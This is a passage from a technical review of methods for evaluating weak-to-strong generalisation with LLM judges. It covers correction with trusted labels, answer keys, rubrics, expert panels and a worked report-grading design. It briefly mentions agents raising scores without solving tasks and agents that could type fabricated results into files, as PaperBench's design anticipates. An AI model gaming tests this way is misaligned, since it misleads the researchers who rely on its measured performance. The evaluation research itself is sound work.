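A good overall correlation doesn't rule out differential error, so researchers would need to repeat this check for each arm. They also shouldn't use the chosen subset for ordinary PPI, which assumes the labelled answers are a random sample.

### Why a judge saves at most about half the labels

Dorner and colleagues found in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

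The argument has two steps. The first concerns ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. No unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the judge grades. PPI with the best weight reaches this limit when the number of unlabelled answers is very large. If ρ is 0.6, for example, 400 labels can do the work of at most 625.

The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge misgrades 100 of the answers. The judge's mistakes are as common as the model's, so measuring the judge's bias takes about as many labels as measuring the model's accuracy directly. The most useful judge with that error rate would reject all 100 wrong answers and also 100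 correct ones. Only half of its rejections would be right, ρ² would be 0.44, and each label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the model's mistakes become rarer, a label's value approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

This also limits the Rogan–Gladen correction. If researchers estimate t and f from a random sample of the model's answers, the corrected score is more precise than the experts' average only when ρ² is above one half. ρ² is never that high when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

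The result rests on several assumptions:

- The true label has two values, such as correct and incorrect. The main theorem also requires a two-valued verdict from the judge, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives probabilities.
- Researchers choose the labelled answers uniformly at random.
- The estimate is unbiased. The method with bounded error rates falls outside the theorem because it allows some bias.
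- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

Whether the last assumption holds depends on the experiment. GPT-4o was far more capable than the students it graded in 2024, so the limit of two need not apply to those studies. The limit is more likely to apply at the frontier, where the judge may be no better than the student.

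The formula from the first step also applies to win rates, although a win rate of 50% doesn't mean that the model fails at half its tasks. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge's errors are balanced, 80% agreement with experts makes each trusted label worth at most 1.56 labels used without the judge. Agreement has to exceed about 85% for each trusted label to be worth more than two.

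In practice, the savings were mostly below a factor of two, even with good judges. On the academic test MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a larger saving from binary verdicts only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving stayed below a factor of two for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts helped a little.

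A high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that a judge reduces the number of trusted labels researchers need. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gives the model the right score, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. Researchers would need as many trusted labels as they would without a judge, because they couldn't know the score was right without checking it.

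### What judges can show without any trusted labels

Vossler and colleagues studied how much researchers can learn from judges' marks alone. They found that with right-or-wrong marking, a better-than-chance judge with equal error rates ranks models correctly. This can still hold when judges treat their own answers differently, if there are at least two judges and four models to rank. With three or more possible marks, even unlimited data may not reveal the true ranking, because different sets of error rates can produce the same marks but imply different rankings.

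Researchers can still test how much a ranking depends on the assumption of equal error rates. Vossler and colleagues built a statistical model that let them gradually relax this assumption and see whether the ranking changed. The ranking hardly changed on GPQA (difficult science questions), MT-Bench and a set of summaries. Its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro and to 0.86 on the mathematics test Omni-MATH.

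Allowing for unknown judge errors also made the margins of error more reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, judged 19 models on three of the tests. The table shows how often the 95% interval for a model's rank contained its true rank.

| Test | Usual method, which allows only for the choice of questions | Method that also allows for judge errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
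| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |

Even the wider intervals fell well short of 95% coverage on Omni-MATH. A stable ranking is also weak evidence about PGR, which depends on the distances between the three scores as well as their order.

For any published gain, a simpler calculation shows how much differential error would produce it without real improvement. Suppose the judge scores the supervisor at 48% and the student at 60%, and a plausible guess is that it accepts 90% of the supervisor's correct answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of its wrong ones (f = 0.2). If the student were only as accurate as its supervisor and t were the same, f would have to be 0.4 for the student, 20 percentage points higher than for the supervisor. In Li's coding experiments, judges were 21 to 26 points more likely to accept a failed patch from a more capable agent, so differential error could account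 for this entire 12-point gain.

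## Standards for long outputs that do not rest on a model's opinion

To correct a judge, researchers need trusted labels that don't come from another judge. For long outputs, these labels can come from a program, an expert-written answer key or rubric, or experts who read the outputs themselves.

| Standard | What it measures | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, proof checker or simulated environment | Whether the output passes a fixed test | Building the test, after which each verdict is cheap | It ignores everything the test leaves out |
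| Expert answer key, applied by a model | Agreement with a known correct answer | Expert time for each question | A wrong key misleads the judge, and good answers that differ from the key lose marks |
| Expert rubric, applied by a model | The share of listed requirements that the output meets | Up to several weeks for each task | An output can meet every requirement and still be poor |
| Expert comparison | Overall quality, as professionals see it | Expert time for each output | Experts disagree, and some outputs are too difficult for them to assess |

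With a key or a rubric, a model still reads the output and gives the verdict, so its opinion matters less but doesn't disappear.

### Programs, proof checkers and environments

Ye and colleagues ran their students' database queries and matched their final answers in mathematics, and neither check depended on how the answer was written. Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, because they accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

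Programs can also check facts within ordinary prose. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell is. A program computed the answers from 45,441 device records, far too many for a person to go through by hand. The models answered in a few sentences and gave the final value in a fixed format, so the program could compare it with the correct one.

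Running code is much more informative than reading it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine so that an agent couldn't get credit for results it had typed into a file. A cheaper version of the test has a model read the code without running it. For OpenAI's o1, one of the models tested, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, even though the full score includes the cheaper version's requirements.

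When an agent operates a computer, a program can inspect the final state of the files or the website. Model judges tend to rely on the agent's own account instead. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges accepted failed tasks about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, it was about twice as often.

### Weak-to-strong training in simulated environments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, from July 2025, used three simulated environments that score an agent's work automatically. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a request, in AlfWorld it does household tasks, and in ScienceWorld it runs science experiments. The weak supervisor was Llama 2 7B and the student was Llama 2 13B.

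1. **Attempts.** The weak supervisor learns from expert demonstrations, then tries each training task several times.
2. **Scores.** The environment gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.
3. **Tree.** The researchers merge the attempts into a tree, in which attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch.
4. **Student.** A search finds the path through the tree with the best average scores, and the student learns to reproduce it.
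5. **Ceiling.** Another copy of the strong model learns from the expert demonstrations. DPO then trains it to prefer them to its own attempts.

The table shows results on new tasks, with PGR calculated from the three scores.

| Measure | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 47.1 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 0.88 |
| WebShop, success rate | 87.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 1.26 |
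| ScienceWorld, average reward | 41.2 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 1.08 |
| ScienceWorld, success rate | 55.5 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 1.41 |
| AlfWorld, average reward | 44.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 0.89 |

These PGRs are far higher than the roughly 10% that Burns and colleagues found on preference data, and a judge's preferences could not have inflated them. But the supervision wasn't purely weak, because the weak model supplied the attempts while the environment's score determined which ones the student learned from. People supervising a superhuman agent might have no such score. To measure what weak supervision achieves alone, researchers would have to let the weak model choose the best attempts and use the environment's score only in the final test.

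### Passing a test and doing good work

Success rate and average reward are both mechanical measures, but someone still had to decide what each would count. On WebShop, the student beat the ceiling by success rate but not by average reward. The success rate was 99% while the average reward was 56.9 out of 100, so "success" can't require a perfect purchase. In one of the paper's examples, the request was for a nutmeg-coloured concealer under $40, suitable for sensitive skin. One agent bought a product that met only some of these conditions, which completed the task but earned a reward of 0.5.

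Even a detailed list of checks can miss what a client cares about. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on real freelance projects, including product design, architecture and video production. They first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that the rubrics were often insufficient because some work, especially design, could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards. They switched to human evaluators, who judged each piece of work as a whole.

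Tuning a method against the test can widen this gap. Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, raised their scores without solving the problem.

### What an answer key does for a judge

With an answer key, a judge can compare each answer with the key instead of working out the solution itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, each taking about an hour to write and check. Another 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench. Six models produced 1,200 answers in total. Three people marked each answer, and any mistake made the whole answer incorrect.

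The table shows how well three judges agreed with these people when marking single answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. It separates questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge was right: no key | Judge was right: expert key | Judge was wrong: no key | Judge was wrong: its own answer as key | Judge was wrong: expert key |
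|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without an answer key, GPT-4o was little better than chance at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. In a weak-to-strong experiment at the frontier, these may be the questions that show the student's extra ability. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, when given the expert keys, also agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did without a key.

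The key has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues altered some keys to be plausible but wrong. With these keys, the judges' average kappa on questions that GPT-4o could answer was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a key and 0.50 with a key from an unrelated question. Even without deliberate changes, 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written keys that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

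Experts may not need to write every key themselves. Keys made from GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed were correct gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for expert-written keys, and the margins of error overlap. However, a judge favours its own answers more when it also wrote the key.

Judges don't always follow the key. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges detected an error in the key and still graded the answer correctly. But *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which a judge's own beliefs override the key it was given.

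Keys are expensive to create, but researchers can reuse them for every arm of an experiment and every new training method. Expert grading costs as much for each new set of answers as it did for the first.

### Judges are lenient without a key

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages. The study first measured what each judge knew about the task, then added a reference answer at different places in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and comparison with human labels showed that the changes were mostly improvements.

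*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the same pattern when 14 models judged feedback on faulty computer programs. The models often recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At these rates, the student's 10-point gain in the worked example would appear as a gain of 2.1 points, which random error could easily hide.

More recent judges still have this problem. Han and colleagues had three models mark 4,530 answers to their solar-cell questions. Six systems wrote the answers, 20.4% of which were correct.

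| Judge | Kappa with the key | Kappa with retrieved passages | Kappa with neither | Accuracy reported with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 62.1% |

The passages the systems had retrieved hardly helped Claude, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken from hundreds of papers. With the passages, Claude accepted 8.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 33.2% of the correct ones. The overall accuracy it reported, 20.8%, was almost exactly right only because these errors cancelled out.

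The leniency also differed between systems. Without an answer key, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the most accurate system, which could query the database directly, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that relied on retrieved text. Claude therefore put the most accurate system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Both Qwen judges ranked the worst system first, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

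### When a reference answer makes judging worse

An answer key works when there is one correct answer, but a long report can be good in many ways. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find the factual errors in summaries of news articles. They varied only what the judge could read alongside the summary. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it didn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

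| What the judge read besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A good summary written by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the good summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge seems to have treated anything missing from the human summary as an error, even when the article supported it. The result comes from one dataset and one judge, though repeat runs gave almost the same figures. On questions with a single correct answer, the same researchers found that a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919.

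*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar split for 14 small models that give verdicts without reasoning first. On JudgeBench, where questions have objectively correct answers, giving the models a reference answer raised most of them to about the level of the best large judges. On RewardBench 2, where many prompts have no single correct answer, 11 of the 14 were more accurate with a checklist than with a reference answer.

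A judge of long reports should therefore have the source material and a list of requirements instead of one model report. A stronger judge doesn't make up for missing source material. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source documents, while the worst scored 0.775 with them.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits quality into requirements that a grader can mark as met or unmet. For a page of advice to a tenant, a rubric might replace "Is this good advice?" with "Does it give the deadline for a claim?" and "Does it name the right tribunal?"

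A detailed rubric can take a lot of work to write. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with one of the paper's original authors, and each rubric took several weeks. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Each requirement has a weight, and the final score is the weighted share of requirements that the agent's work meets.

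Grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a model applies the rubrics instead. Using OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt. Measured against expert verdicts, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. The model's errors therefore still affect the result, but each one affects a single requirement instead of the whole verdict.

HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, applies rubrics to medical conversations. To check its graders, OpenAI had two to five physicians judge whether an answer met a requirement in each of 29,511 cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) used these labels to test Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The model's F1 score against individual physicians was 0.698, while the physicians' score against one another was 0.672. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves, but the physicians often disagreed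 about even a narrow requirement.

Changing the grader can change a measured gain. Gemma was more lenient than HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, on requirements written for a particular conversation but stricter on 34 general ones, so no single correction can fix both differences. If weak-to-strong training mostly improved a student's performance on the general requirements, the two graders' scores could show quite different gains.

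In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of judge model and prompt had similar accuracy, from 92.7% to 98.3%, but longer and more detailed prompts made the judges much stricter. Researchers should therefore use the same judge prompt for every arm.

Judges also share mistakes when they apply rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that one judge had got wrong. Three other models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

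Researchers can also use requirements to test a judge without expert labels. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) took writing prompts with five requirements and had a model answer each prompt in full, then with one, two, three and four requirements removed. Answers to the fuller prompts should meet more of the original requirements, which gives a known ranking. People's rankings correlated with it at 0.957, Qwen2.5-72B's at 0.936, and those of two existing reward models at only 0.754 and 0.825.

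In a weak-to-strong experiment, each arm could write its own set of such answers. If the judge ranked the supervisor's answers correctly but not the student's, researchers would know that it made different errors on the two sets. The test checks only whether an answer meets its requirements, so it wouldn't reveal bias in how the judge assesses reasoning or style.

### Comparison by human experts

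Experts can assess an output as a whole, including qualities that a rubric leaves out. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, which took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They know which work is the agent's, so their verdicts aren't blind. A weak-to-strong experiment could blind its evaluators by hiding which arm produced each output.

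Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. But the best agent in 2025 passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. When the evaluators compared the work of two agents, which is closer to comparing a student with its supervisor, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a pass rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, random agreement would be only about 52%, so high agreement between evaluators would be much more informative.

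Experts can also replace the stronger judge in experiments where people are the weak supervisors. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) is based on this design. Sandwiching is closer to the real problem than using a small model in place of a person. Ye and colleagues' experiment with hurried paid workers had non-expert supervisors, but GPT-4o graded the results instead of experts.

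Experts can disagree widely about a long answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 marks. The examiner who gave 1 mark did so because the essay left out the legal provision that decided the case. Three AI models gave the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5. These marks are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark near that average. A judge can therefore match the experts' average without settling the question that divides them.

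Some studies drop the cases that experts can't agree on. Krumdick and colleagues excluded 14% of their answers for this reason, even though they had designed the questions to have clear answers. The share would probably be higher for advice or essays. If the disputed answers came mostly from one arm of the experiment, excluding them could bias the comparison.

Other outputs may be too difficult for any expert to judge. Splitting such an output into small requirements helps if an expert can check each one, as in PaperBench. A program can check calculations that no person could repeat, as with the solar-cell records. Sometimes the only good test is to wait and see whether the work succeeds. The Remote Labor Index excluded projects of this kind, such as improving a website's position in search results. None of these methods can show whether a long argument is sound as a whole when no expert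 can follow it.

### When the gain depends on whose preferences count

Even if experts or ordinary users supply the labels, a gain measured against one group's preferences may not hold for another's. In May 2026, Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on other datasets of the same general kind. The table shows the student's lead over its weak supervisor, in percentage points, for three of their experiments.

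| Student | Trained on | Lead on that dataset | Lead on two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on weak labels in the standard way | UltraFeedback | +1.74 | HelpSteer3 +5.79, Anthropic Helpful +0.60 |
| Qwen, trained with ANCHOR | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | UltraFeedback +4.69, Anthropic Helpful −2.61 |
| Qwen, trained with SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | About +3.4 | Anthropic Harmless −8.49, RAIL −2.67 |

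ANCHOR, the paper's method, keeps the student's internal representations close to what they were before training. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer, and the weak model uses them to choose a label.

Anyone who tested the SEAM student only on PKU-SafeRLHF would consider it a clear success. Such failures weren't the norm, however. With standard training, the student beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, these students fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the rest would remain even with correct labels, because the datasets differ in their prompts, their answers and what their labellers valued.

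These students were reward models, so the results don't directly show what would happen to a student that writes reports. But the results suggest that researchers should decide whose judgement they want to measure before recruiting a panel, and test against a second panel if they want to make a general claim.

### A combined design for long reports

Suppose researchers want to know how well a weak supervisor can train a student to write reports for a housing charity. They use 300 prompts, each with a database of repair requests, a folder of tenancy rules and an instruction to write a five-page report on one district. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling model each answer every prompt.

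1. **Checkable part.** Each report has to include ten figures, such as the median waiting time for repairs, in a fixed format. A program computes the correct values from the database and marks each figure right or wrong. It also checks that every quotation appears in the source documents. The student never receives these verdicts in training, and the researchers keep some districts back for the final test.
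2. **Expert sample.** The researchers choose 100 prompts at random. Two housing specialists read all three reports for each prompt without knowing which model wrote them, and decide whether the charity could use each one. A third specialist settles disagreements, and the researchers publish how often that was necessary. At half an hour per report, the first two readings take 300 hours.
3. **Model judge.** A judge reads all 900 reports, together with the source documents and a rubric that the specialists wrote, and decides whether each report is usable. The researchers then use the expert sample to correct its scores separately for each arm.

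The judge's part can use the method from *GPBam* (2026), which grades essays from German law exams. Three models from different developers mark each essay, and the essay receives the median mark. The same models also mark three control answers for every case: the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If similar controls were used for the housing reports, a judge that accepted a good report about the wrong district would fail, and the researchers could replace it before grading anything else.

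With only 100 prompts in the expert sample, even the corrected PGR would have a wide margin of error.

The researchers should report the results separately instead of averaging them. They might look like this:

| Measure | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures, checked by the program | 40% | 43% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Usable reports, according to the judge | 50% | 64% | 72% | 0.64 |
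| Usable reports, after correction with the expert sample | 42% | 50% | 68% | 0.31 |

In this example, the judge's scores alone would suggest that the student had recovered almost two thirds of the gap. The correction halves that fraction, which means the judge scored the student too leniently. The program's results also show that the student got hardly any more figures right than its supervisor, so most of the improvement the specialists recognised must have come from something else, such as clearer explanations or better use of the tenancy rules.
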